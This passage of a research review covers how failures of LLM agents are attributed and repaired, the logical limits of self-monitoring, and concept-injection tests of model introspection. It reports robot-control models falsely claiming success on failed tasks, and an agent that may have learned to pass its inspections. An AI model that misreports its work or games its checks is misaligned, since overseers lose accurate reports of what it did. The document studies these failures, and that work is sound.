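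Some failures have no decisive step under this definition. Suppose a travel-booking agent selects the wrong date at step 3 and the wrong city at step 9, for unrelated reasons. Correcting either step alone still leaves a useless booking.

The usual test for attribution methods is Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. For each log, people marked which agent caused the failure and at which step. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent.

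### Judging from the log

The simplest method is to have a language model read the whole log at once and name the step it judges responsible for the failure. The model can also go through the log one step at a time, or repeatedly split it in half and keep the half it thinks contains the error. None of these methods explicitly tracks how information passes from one step to another.

DeFA, a system by Deng and colleagues, represents a run as a graph that links each request to its result and each step to the earlier steps whose content it uses. It flags suspicious steps, then traces where each suspected error came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it. Finally, a language model uses these links to choose the decisive step. For long logs, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

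With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7 percent of the Who&When logs. The same model got 17.9 percent right when it read each log once, and 43.5 percent with the best rival method. DeFA had the right step among its final candidates in 83.2 percent of the logs, so it often failed only when choosing among them. Removing the links between these candidates lowered accuracy to 40.2 percent, which suggests that the links help separate the original error from its consequences. DeFA still had difficulty with long logs, finding the right step in only 17.2 percent of those with 33 to 130 steps.

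*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a system that diagnoses failed runs using many narrow checks instead of one broad question. It summarises each step's purpose, reasoning and actions, then checks for ten types of failure, such as stopping too early or repeating a step without reason. One check, for example, uses a language model to judge whether an action fits the purpose stated just before it. After collecting all the failures it detects, the system selects the one that best explains the run's outcome.

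To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues built AgentErrata, a set of 303 logs. They took runs that had succeeded and inserted faults that made them fail, so they knew where each fault was. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, AgentScope found the exact faulty step in about 28 to 31 percent of the logs, while a plain judge that read each log once found it in 2 to 4 percent. AgentScope also named the right type of failure in 42 to 46 percent of the logs, about twice as often as the plain judge.

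This comparison favours AgentScope, because the inserted faults were of the same ten types it checks for. On Who&When with GPT-5.1, AgentScope did little or no better than a judge that went through the log step by step. Bi and colleagues say this is partly because Who&When generally marks the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the failure with the greatest effect on the outcome, which may come later.

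| Method | Model | Logs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the log | GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 17.9% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 52.7% |
| One reading of the log | GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | AgentErrata | 2–4% |
| AgentScope | GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | AgentErrata | 28–31% |
| AgentScope | GPT-5.1 | Who&When, automatically built agent teams | 25.4% |
| AgentScope | GPT-5.1 | Who&When, hand-built agent teams | 22.4% |

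Newer models do better even without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found that Claude Opus 5 located the right step in 50.8 percent of the shorter Who&When logs in their test set (9 steps on average) and 35.7 percent of the longer ones (29 steps on average). The best of the much smaller models they tested located it in only 10.7 percent of the longer logs, so the lead of models like Opus 5 on those logs seems considerable, though the paper describes it as modest.

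Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the failing step from a model's activations as it read a log. With a small model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found 47.6 percent of the failing steps in the shorter logs, while the model itself found 14.3 percent when given the best prompt. They conclude that the model has information it fails to express. They may be right, but the classifier was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark and the prompted model was not, so some of the classifier's advantage could come from learning where in a log mistakes tend to occur.

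All of these tests measure how well a model can diagnose a failure from another agent's logs. They provide little evidence about whether an agent can diagnose its own failures.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

A judge that reads a log can only estimate what would have happened if a step had been different, because the log records one course of events. Testing whether a step caused the failure requires an intervention. In a controlled replay, developers restore the situation just before the suspect step, correct only that step, and let the agent continue.

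One successful replay proves little, because the agent might have succeeded anyway on a second try. In *LEAF* (2026), Xie, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 retry 57 robot tasks that it had failed, with no record of the failure and no change to the task. It succeeded on 11 of them at the next attempt. Developers therefore also need replays in which they keep the original step:

effect of step t = P(success | do(correct step t)) − P(success | do(keep step t))

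Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 replays with step 16 corrected and in 2 of 10 with the original step. The correction raises the success rate by an estimated 60 percentage points, which is good evidence that the step mattered. If the agent instead succeeded in 7 of 10 replays with the original step, most of the apparent improvement would have come from rerunning the task. If the developers had also switched to a stronger model for the corrected runs, they could not tell which change had helped.

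The correction must also be something the agent could reasonably have done at that point. Inserting the finished answer at step 1 would turn almost any failure into a success without revealing anything about the cause. DeFA's judge assesses whether a correct alternative was feasible and would have prevented the failure, but it does this from the log, without rerunning the agent.

Replaying a run can be expensive, and it is sometimes impossible because an agent cannot unsend an email or a website may have changed since the original run. Deng and colleagues list several systems that do use additional runs, including CausalFlow and REFLECT, which intervene on individual steps or replay a run with a patch.

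The labels in Who&When come from people who read the logs rather than replaying the runs, so accuracy measures agreement with their judgements. AgentErrata's labels are better grounded because researchers inserted the faults into runs that had succeeded. But an inserted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

### Robots that retry their own failed tasks

Xie and colleagues' experiments from November 2026 come closer to self-diagnosis. Language models sent commands to a simulated robot arm and received camera images and the arm's position in return. The benchmark has 40 tasks, each with three variants and a trap that is left out of the instructions. For example, a key turns only anticlockwise, or a card is too thin to pick up until the robot slides it over the edge of a board.

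The researchers distinguish traps from slips. A slip, such as a missed grasp, may disappear if the robot repeats the same action, whereas a trap makes the obvious strategy fail every time. To validate each variant, they ran two scripted programs. The one that had information about the hidden cause succeeded, and the one that didn't failed.

The models were good at correcting slips. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first attempt in 50.0 percent of the variants, and Opus 5.5 in 47.5 percent. In 87 percent of its first-attempt successes, GPT-6 Astra had made an error and corrected it. Within three attempts, the success rate rose to 86.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 82.5 percent for Opus 5.5. First attempts failed most often on tasks with misleading shapes, hidden physical properties or several traps in a row.

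For a closer test, the researchers chose eight tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physics and collected each model's failed first attempts. They gave the record of each failure to a fresh copy of the same model, which then had one more attempt at the task. The copy received one of four levels of information, each adding to the one before:

1. The previous attempt failed.
2. The result missed the goal by a measured amount.
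3. A particular physical fact caused the failure.
4. A particular sequence of actions would work.

The researchers repeated the whole test twice for each model. The table gives the share of retries that succeeded.

| Model | Failures tested | Failure only | Plus measured error | Plus physical cause | Plus working repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 15 | 43.3% | 53.3% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
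| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 27.8% | 25.0% | 61.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 | 28.6% | 50.0% | 71.4% | 85.7% |

This controlled replay varies the information the agent has. Telling the agent the physical cause raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points for Opus 5.5, about 43 for GPT-6 Astra and about 33 for Sonnet 5.5.

A sorting task shows how a model can miss the cause of its failure. The robot has to put two red cubes in a red box and two blue cubes in a blue box, but an almost invisible lid covers the blue box. On its first attempt, Opus 5.5 left both blue cubes on the lid and reported success. On a retry, told only that it had failed, it commanded the gripper down to 4.5 cm, but the gripper stopped at 6.1 cm. The model concluded that the cube had hit the wall of the box and moved the cube slightly inward. When the gripper stopped at the same height again, the model decided that the cube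 was on the floor of the box.

Another copy of the model also learned that a cube released over the box would come to rest on a lid. It closed the empty gripper, lowered it slowly and found the obstruction at 6.1 cm. It then pushed the lid off and completed the task. Its instructions did not include checking for an obstruction or removing it.

### Is diagnosis the bottleneck?

Xie and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck for the strongest models. The results for Opus 5.5 fit this well, because the model could usually plan and carry out a repair once it knew the cause. Sonnet 5.5 still failed in 39 percent of retries after learning the cause. Its first grasp held the object in only 30 percent of cases, compared with 68 percent for Opus 5.5, so it often needed better control of the arm as well as a better diagnosis.

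In the same benchmark, the researchers also examined retries by four models that knew only that they had failed. In 36 attempts at the sorting task, no model removed the lid. In another task, a card with one heavy end tips off a shelf if the robot slides that end out first. After failing this way, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 made the same mistake in 10 of 11 retries. When these two models missed a cause, about half the time they attributed the failure to a slip in execution and adjusted their speed, force or distance. In another third of cases, they treated the anomaly as a normal part of the scene.

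The samples in the information test are small, though. The two rounds used the same failures, so Opus 5.5's 93.3 percent comes from 15 failures, each tried twice, not 30 independent cases. With 14 successes out of 15, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 99 percent. The drop when Opus 5.5 also received a working repair was three runs out of 30. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model followed the instructions too rigidly, but chance could also explain the drop.

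Xie and colleagues designed the tasks so that a program would succeed if it knew the hidden cause and fail if it didn't. It is therefore less surprising that learning the cause helped so much here than it would be for an agent whose task is simply long or whose tools are unreliable. The hints also suggest the fix as well as the cause. Telling an agent that is trying to put a cube in a box that "there is a lid" nearly amounts to telling it to remove the lid. The experiment is strong evidence that these models often fail to find a hidden physical cause by themselves, but weaker evidence about what limits agents in general.

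### Reading one's own log

An agent that continues after a failure can draw on its earlier reasoning and commands. Xie and colleagues tested how much this helps by varying what Opus 5.5 kept from its 57 failed attempts. Each version had up to two more tries.

| What the model kept | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 of 57 |
| Camera images | 22 of 57 |
| Images, arm positions and status messages | 29 of 57 |
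| Everything, including its own reasoning and commands | 36 of 57 |

All versions except the first also kept the verdict on each attempt. Keeping everything added 22 recoveries. Keeping the record of what had happened to the robot, but none of the model's reasoning or commands, added 15 of these, and an outside observer could have had that record. The model's reasoning and commands may account for the other seven, but the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. Another model could also have read the reasoning, since it was written text. The agents used their histories to correct themselves, but this does not show that they had privileged access to the causes of their failures.

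An agent's mistakes can also persist in its written reasoning. On two tasks with hard-to-see failures, including the one with the lid, the models reported success in 85 percent of their failed attempts. In 69 percent of the false reports by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model had noticed something odd and explained it away. Leniency towards their own actions may contribute to the false reports, but so does a lack of checking, since the models looked at the scene after releasing the last object in only 14 percent of them. Instructing Opus 5.5 to verify every goal raised its success rate on these failures from 0 to only 13 percent, whereas telling it the cause raised the rate to 88 percent.

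The agents did somewhat better with instructions to investigate. Xie and colleagues wrote LEAF-Lite, a short set of rules that requires an agent to make a small, reversible test before any action it cannot easily undo. If a movement stops short, the agent must treat this as a sign that one of its beliefs is wrong. After a failed attempt, it must change a named decision, such as which end of the card to pull, and not just the speed or force. With these rules, GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded within three attempts in 90.0 percent of the variants, up from 75.0 percent, and its rate of false success reports fell from 22 to 14 percent. The rules came from failures on the same benchmark, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

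### From a diagnosis to a repair

Meta-AQUA used its diagnoses to decide what to learn, and developers now do something similar with language-model agents. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise agents' instructions for spreadsheet tasks. On 100 new tasks, agents with these instructions scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher than agents whose instructions came from the original failure-analysis method.

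*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system that handles customer service for a food-delivery company. A stronger outside model inspects the agent's conversations and works out whether each failure came from the agent or from something else, such as a faulty tool. If the agent was at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision, constructs a better one and uses it to train the agent. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42 to 1.97 percent. The outside model also drove the inspections that produced these figures, so the agent may partly have learned to pass its inspections. But customer satisfaction also rose. It started 4.6 points below that of the commercial model the agent was meant to replace and ended at about the same level.

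Here too, the way an agent learned from its failures mattered as much as the diagnosis. The training method that Jiang and colleagues adopted kept the agent's pass rate on simulated cases at 94.1 percent. When they trained it on the same kind of repairs with a common method called preference optimisation, it learned to hand customers over to a person immediately and passed only 15.1 percent. Learning from a failure can make a system worse, and this result is much stronger evidence of that than Meta-AQUA's one story.

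Running a system again after a repair can also test the diagnosis. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, which works on fixed sequences of tools and language-model calls. FlowFixer writes checks for each stage, such as whether a travel plan stays within the budget, and uses violations to locate the faulty stage and propose a change. It then runs the changed workflow. Ma and colleagues report that 71.3 percent of the repairs succeeded. A successful repair makes the diagnosis more plausible but does not prove it. For example, adding a final budget check might fix the travel plan whether the error was in the prices or the arithmetic.

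### What a log leaves out

A log may not contain the fact that explains the failure. The camera images did not clearly show the transparent lid, and the only clue was that the gripper stopped 1.6 cm too high. Rereading the log could suggest an obstruction, but confirming it required another movement, as in active diagnosis on spacecraft.

Developers may also discard useful information when they save or shorten a log. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, TraceElephant, in which access to complete records of a run substantially improved failure attribution. But Huo and colleagues note that a single run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. Developers therefore often have to decide what to keep before they know what went wrong.

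Omissions are especially easy to miss. If an agent never checks whether a file exists, its log has no entry for the missing check. Cox and Ram had the same difficulty with forgetting, which they describe as the absence of a successful memory retrieval rather than an event. They solved it by giving Meta-AQUA an explicit way to represent something that was in its memory but that it had failed to retrieve. A language model's log doesn't show an omission unless the agent or its developers write down in advance what should happen.

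The log also leaves out the computation that produced each step. Meta-AQUA's designers built it to record the knowledge it used for each decision. A language-model agent's log contains the reasoning that the model wrote, but not the activations that produced it. If the agent wrote that the cube was on the floor of the box, someone reading the log can see that sentence but cannot tell what inside the model led to it.

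## What a system can and cannot read of its own internals

An agent's log does not record the activations that produced it, but the model did compute them. Two kinds of limit determine whether later steps of the same model can read them back. Limits of construction come from how the designers connected the parts. For example, a rover cannot read the voltage of a wire that has no voltage sensor, but an engineer could add one. Limits of logic hold for every machine, so no design can include a small part that holds a complete description of every state of the machine around it.

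### Two short proofs

Part of a system's memory cannot hold a different description for every state of the whole system. A system with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, while a part with m bits, where m is smaller than n, can be in only 2ᵐ. If that part has to describe the state of the whole, at least two states of the whole must share a description. With n = 3 and m = 2, there are eight states but only four possible descriptions.

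This limit does not apply to coarse descriptions. In the Cassini simulation, Livingstone's model allowed as many as 10⁴³ combinations of modes, but 18 bytes are enough to identify any one of them. The description is this short because it leaves out almost everything about the spacecraft, such as the exact temperature of each valve. The proof also applies only to a description that the part holds all at once. A program can examine its memory piece by piece, or save a snapshot to a larger disk and study that.

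A program can contain its own complete code. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) proves that any system capable of general computation can run a program that prints its own full description, much as Minsky had argued. But the code stays the same while the program's state changes, and having the code does not let the program predict everything it will do.

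The second proof concerns prediction. Suppose a machine has to answer yes or no, and it first consults a predictor of its own answer and then gives the opposite answer. The predictor is wrong every time, and more computing power would not help.

This works only if the machine receives the prediction before it acts and then does something different. An observer who keeps the prediction hidden from the machine can be right every time, and so can someone who works out the answer afterwards from a recording. Most machines aren't built to contradict predictions.

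A probabilistic prediction can be correct even for some machines built to contradict predictions about them. Let q be the predicted probability that the machine answers yes. If the machine answers yes with probability 1 − q, a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right. If it answers yes whenever q is below 0.5 and no otherwise, every forecast is off by at least 0.5. According to Svozil, a proof that no prediction can be correct needs, in general, a function that changes every possible answer. Negation changes both yes and no, but replacing q with 1 − q leaves 0.5 unchanged.

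### Limits on physical observers

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a limit of the first kind for physics. An observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether it evolves deterministically or randomly. For the classical case, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the same reason as the counting proof, which is that the observer has fewer independently variable quantities than the whole system. If two states of the system leave the observer in the same state, the observer cannot tell them apart, though many other pairs may be easy to distinguish.

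Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, extended the second proof from prediction to observation and memory. An inference device, in this theory, is a pair of functions of the universe's entire history u. X(u) is how someone has set up the device, including the question it must answer, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to "does Γ equal γ?":

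whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise

Suppose Γ is the device's own answer, and the device is asked whether that answer is no. To be correct, it would have to say yes exactly when it says no. This is impossible, so every device fails to infer at least one quantity. The result holds under any laws of physics, even if someone has already given the device the correct answer. But Wolpert also shows that for any single quantity, some possible device infers it. The theorem therefore rules out a device that is guaranteed to be right about everything, but allows one that is almost always right about what its users care about.

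Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, studied systems that exchange a limited amount of information with their surroundings. Such a system needs internal standards of comparison to make sense of what it receives, as a person needs a ruler to measure a table. They proved that a system cannot use one of these standards to determine the size or complete input-output behaviour of that standard or any other inside the system. They proved this by counting bits, since a standard takes more bits to build than it can read. They concluded that adding supervisory layers can never complete a self-model.

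Fields and colleagues also conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" in humans and machines alike. That goes further than the theorem, because an incomplete report can still depend on what it describes. A fuel gauge leaves out most facts about a car, but its reading depends on the fuel in the tank. A confabulated report lacks such a connection. Fields and colleagues add that a system cannot test its self-model empirically, although it can learn one with feedback from its environment. Bongard's robot had that kind of feedback when it checked its body models against measured tilts.

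### Which assumptions fit a computer program

The counting proof applies to any program with finite memory, and the second proof to any program that consults a predictor and then does something other than what it predicted. Some of the physical assumptions fit software less well. One of Svozil's arguments assumes that measuring a system always changes it, but software can copy a value from memory without changing the original. It can also pause a program, copy its entire state and run the copy on another computer. Given the same inputs and random numbers, the copy can predict what the original will do, as long as the original never consults the copy.

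Fields and colleagues treat each component as a black box to the others. Whether this is true of a program depends on its design. In 3-LISP, for example, a program can read and change a description of its own execution.

Even with access to a program's code, no general method can determine what function it computes. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Fields and colleagues cite. A single pass through a language model is an easier case because it always ends after a fixed number of steps, so in principle someone could try every input. But this would take far too much computation in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens.

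### How information moves through a language model

A language model's computation forms a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Let h(t, k) be the residual stream at position t after layer k. Then

h(t, k) = fₖ( h(1, k−1), h(2, k−1), …, h(t, k−1) )

where fₖ is what layer k does. A layer receives the running sum from the layers below it, at its own position and at earlier ones. It gets nothing from its own level or above.

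Suppose layer 9 of the 12-layer GPT-2 forms some result at position 5. Layers 10 to 12 can read it, both there and at later positions. Layer 3 cannot read it at position 5, because layer 3 runs before layer 9. The result exists by the time the model processes position 6, but layer 3 still cannot read it there, because the software typically keeps a separate store of earlier results for each layer, and attention in layer 3 searches only its own store.

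This arrangement makes training faster, because the computer can process all the positions in a text together, one layer at a time. If layer 3 needed the result of layer 9 from the previous position, the computer would have to process the positions one after another. Designers could add such a connection and accept slower training, so the limit comes from a design choice.

In a standard transformer, information from a high layer can reach a lower one only through the chosen token, which enters the bottom layer at the next position. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, whereas a vector of 768 16-bit numbers takes up 12,288 bits. For example, the model can later read that it wrote "Paris", but it cannot directly read that "Lyon" was almost as probable.

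| Part | Can a later computation read it? | Path | What it can only infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input text | Yes | Enters at the first layer, then spreads by attention | Who wrote it |
| Its own earlier output | Yes | Software adds each token to the input | Whether the model wrote it or someone pasted it in |
| Written reasoning | Yes, while it stays in the input | Same as other text | The computation that produced the words |
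| Activations at earlier positions | In part | Attention, from lower layers only | Results from the same layer and above |
| Activations in later layers | No | None, except through the next token | What those layers computed |
| Weights | No | They shape every result but do not arrive as data | Their values, roughly, from their effects |
| Training history | No | Only its effects on the weights, and any documents about it | Which examples caused a habit |
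| Sampling settings | No | Software applies them after the last layer | Their values, from the style of the text |

Fields and colleagues explain that each connection has access only to its own weight, and only to apply it. An agent with file access could open a copy of its weights, but it would read them as input, as an outsider would.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work in which models trained to take risks could describe this tendency. The training had changed their weights, but a model can describe a habit without any record of the training that produced it.

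Developers can give a model some information about its own operation without changing the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the code around an agent's model that builds prompts and manages state. A harness could write the sampling settings into each prompt, and the model could then report them as easily as it reports the date.

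A model can have access to information about its own internals without using it. For instance, its activations can contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, while its stated confidence hardly reflects that signal. Its written reasoning can also omit what determined an answer.

Controlling an activation may be harder still. In *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026), four open models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to maximise a score. The models were not told that the score came from their own activations, for example from how positively they represented the sentence. In one test, measured positivity rose over the turns, but it followed a similar trend when the researchers rewarded low values or gave random scores. Some settings produced statistically significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

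### The case of sampling temperature

Temperature is a setting that determines how random a model's choice of tokens is. If the last layer gives token i a score zᵢ, the software picks it with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0. At T = 0.5, the software picks the less likely one 2 percent of the time, and at T = 1.5, 21 percent of the time. The model computes the same scores in both cases, so nothing inside that step reveals the temperature.

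Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, got Gemini Pro 1.0 to report correctly whether its temperature was high or low. When they only asked for an estimate, the model usually answered that it had no such setting. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love "hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

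Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the style led to the report. They reject another example, in which a model described how it had composed a poem. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They think this description most likely imitated what human writers say about their work.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether models' reports of their own temperature follow the actual setting or only the style of the text they produced. They asked four GPT and Gemini models, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after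 a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting.

In a second study, each model judged whether sentences written by itself or another model had been generated at a low or high temperature. The models did no better than chance, and they were no more accurate about themselves than about other models. This is good evidence that these models had no usable access to their temperature setting. It also suggests that the two elephant sentences were a favourable case. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen Gemini Pro 1.0 because its text varied more with temperature than a newer version's did, and they did not set out to measure how often it was right.

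A model could in principle do better by using its activations. In the example with two tokens, choosing the less likely one twice in ten choices is about 24 times as probable at a sampling temperature of 1.5 as at 0.5. Later layers can use earlier activations that reflect how expected each token was, which an observer with only the text lacks. But a second copy of the model could process the same text and compute much the same activations, so whether the first copy has privileged access depends on whether the second counts as an outsider.

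### Thin and thick introspection

The dispute over temperature is partly about how to define introspection. Comșa and Shanahan call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process linking that state or mechanism to the report. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* calls this the thin definition and Song and colleagues' alternative a thicker one. The thicker definition requires introspection to yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

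Song and colleagues support the thick definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and hands them the thermometer. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. A causal process links the person's internal state to the report, but few people would call this introspection, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

The earlier definition of introspection lies between the two. It excludes reports that a system infers from its outward behaviour, but does not require the system to do better than an outsider.

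| Report | Thin definition | Definition used here | Thick definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct temperature, inferred from the model's own sentence | Yes | No | No |
| Depends on an activation, but an outsider could infer the same from the text just as reliably and cheaply | Yes | Yes | No |
| Depends on an activation that leaves no trace in the text and is costly for outsiders to read | Yes | Yes | Yes |

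The choice of definition matters most to people who want to use the reports. If a report meets only the thin definition, they could learn as much by showing the text to another model. A report that meets the thick definition could give them information that would otherwise take more work to get. The thick definition also makes introspection depend on other people's tools, because a model would no longer count as introspecting once someone invented an easier way to read the same activations.

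Aoki and colleagues propose a test of privileged access that doesn't depend on how much computation a method uses. It requires that the model can access the information because its internal states encode it, and that an observer with only the input and output text cannot reliably recover it. Under this test, a model that estimated its temperature from its activations could have privileged access, even if a copy of the model could do the same. Under the thick definition, the copy might count as a third party whose method uses no more computation, in which case the original would have no privileged access.

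Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that even a reliable causal link would not be enough for introspection. A person who feels pain cannot be mistaken about whose pain it is, but a model judging its temperature from text could be judging someone else's text. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge that a model can be given another model's conversation and continue it as if it were the author, so they kept the sentence and the report within a single response. Zakharova also holds that introspection requires a lasting subject, which language models lack. Whether or not that is right, it matters little to someone who only wants to know if a report is accurate. Mistaken identity does matter in practice, because a model might well report that its own temperature was high if someone had pasted a wild sentence into its earlier output.

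### Who checks the checker

If one part of a system monitors another, the monitor can fail too, so it seems to need its own monitor, which needs another, and so on. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, shows that having several devices cover one another's gaps, with an overseer picking the right one for each question, does not provide a way out. The overseer and the devices together form one larger device, to which the same proof applies.

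Wolpert also proves that two devices checking each other cannot both infer each other's answers if people can set up each one independently of the other. Suppose that Alice has to say whether Bob is answering yes, and Bob has to say whether Alice is answering no. If both were right, Alice would say yes exactly when Bob does, and Bob would say yes exactly when Alice says no, so they cannot both be right. As before, the proof rules out only a guarantee, and two programs can still catch many of each other's errors.

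Adding monitors also causes more false alarms and introduces code that may have faults of its own. If each of three independent monitors raises a false alarm in 2 percent of healthy cases, at least one will do so in about 6 percent of them.

Engineers therefore tend to end the chain with something simple. A watchdog timer, for example, is a counter that restarts a computer unless the software regularly resets the count. It contains no model of the software and has so few ways to fail that engineers can test it thoroughly. But it would not detect a program that kept resetting the count while computing wrong answers.

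The chain can also end outside the system, as when a spacecraft enters safe mode and waits for instructions from people on the ground. People make mistakes too, but a fault on board does not impair their judgement, and they can use larger computers than the spacecraft carries.

Software outside a language model can save the activations from every layer and position, including those that the model's lower layers cannot read, and it can run the same input again. It still needs a way to interpret the activations, and whoever builds it has to check its interpretations against cases with known answers, which concept injection supplies.

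## Whether language models can detect their own internal states

The concept-injection test adds a known pattern to a model's activations but leaves its text input unchanged, so a report that changes with the pattern must depend on the activations. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised the test in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Other groups have since repeated it on models whose weights anyone can download. They mostly agree that some models report some injections, but disagree about what produces the reports and whether that process counts as introspection.

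### Extracting, injecting and asking

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. The main experiment worked as follows:

1. **Extract the concept.** The model receives the request "Tell me about bread", and the software records the residual stream at one layer, just before the answer begins. It does the same for many other words. The vector for bread is the difference: v = h(bread) − average of h(other words).
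2. **Inject it.** In a new conversation, the software adds this vector at a chosen strength to the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.
3. **Ask.** The prompt explains that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into the model's network. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. **Score the answer.** Another language model reads the answer and counts it as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

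Control trials use the same prompt without an injection. The order of events in the last step matters because a model can also detect an injection from its own output. In one trial that did not count as a success, Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. The model's output began with a denial that it detected anything, but then the word appeared mid-sentence and the answer changed.

### Four criteria

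Lindsey requires a report to meet four criteria before it counts as introspective:

- **Accuracy:** The description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding:** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
- **Internality:** The influence does not pass through the model's earlier output.
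- **Metacognitive representation:** The model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words.

Grounding and internality together come close to the definition of introspection used here. The metacognitive criterion is stricter. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may naturally begin with "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that has become the most likely next word. It can give this answer without having registered that it was in an unusual state.

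Asking the model whether there was an injection makes this shortcut harder, because pushing it towards "love" does not in itself push it towards answering "yes". Lindsey calls this indirect evidence and did not locate a metacognitive representation inside the model.

### Results for Claude

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials.

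A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore informative, but a "no" was only weak evidence that nothing had been injected. If half of 100 trials contained an injection and the model detected 10 of those 50 with no false alarms, it would answer "no" in 90 trials, 40 of which contained an injection.

The best layer for injection in Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the model. The model tended to miss weak injections, while strong ones took over its answer. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it described a speck of dust as though it could see one. In another trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

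The model noticed injected abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal", most often. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 in 100. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the right concept.

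These experiments can verify only that the model detected an injection and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 also described how some injections felt, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details.

### Answers that someone else wrote

Another experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier activations without being asked to introspect. The model had to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the answer an accident.

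Lindsey then repeated the test but added the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the inserted answer. The model now accepted "bread" as its own more often. Injecting the vector after the answer did not have this effect, and injecting an unrelated word did not explain it. The model therefore seems to judge whether it wrote a word partly from what it had computed beforehand.

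The experiment also shows how a grounded report can come with a confabulated explanation. After accepting "bread", the model invented a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind, when the real reason was the injection.

This effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the model, a different layer from the one where injections worked best in the main experiment. Lindsey concludes that several narrow mechanisms probably produce these results, rather than one general ability to inspect activations.

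In another test, models could often name an injected concept and repeat exactly the sentence they were reading. This makes it less likely that they mistook the injection for part of the text.

### A push towards "yes"

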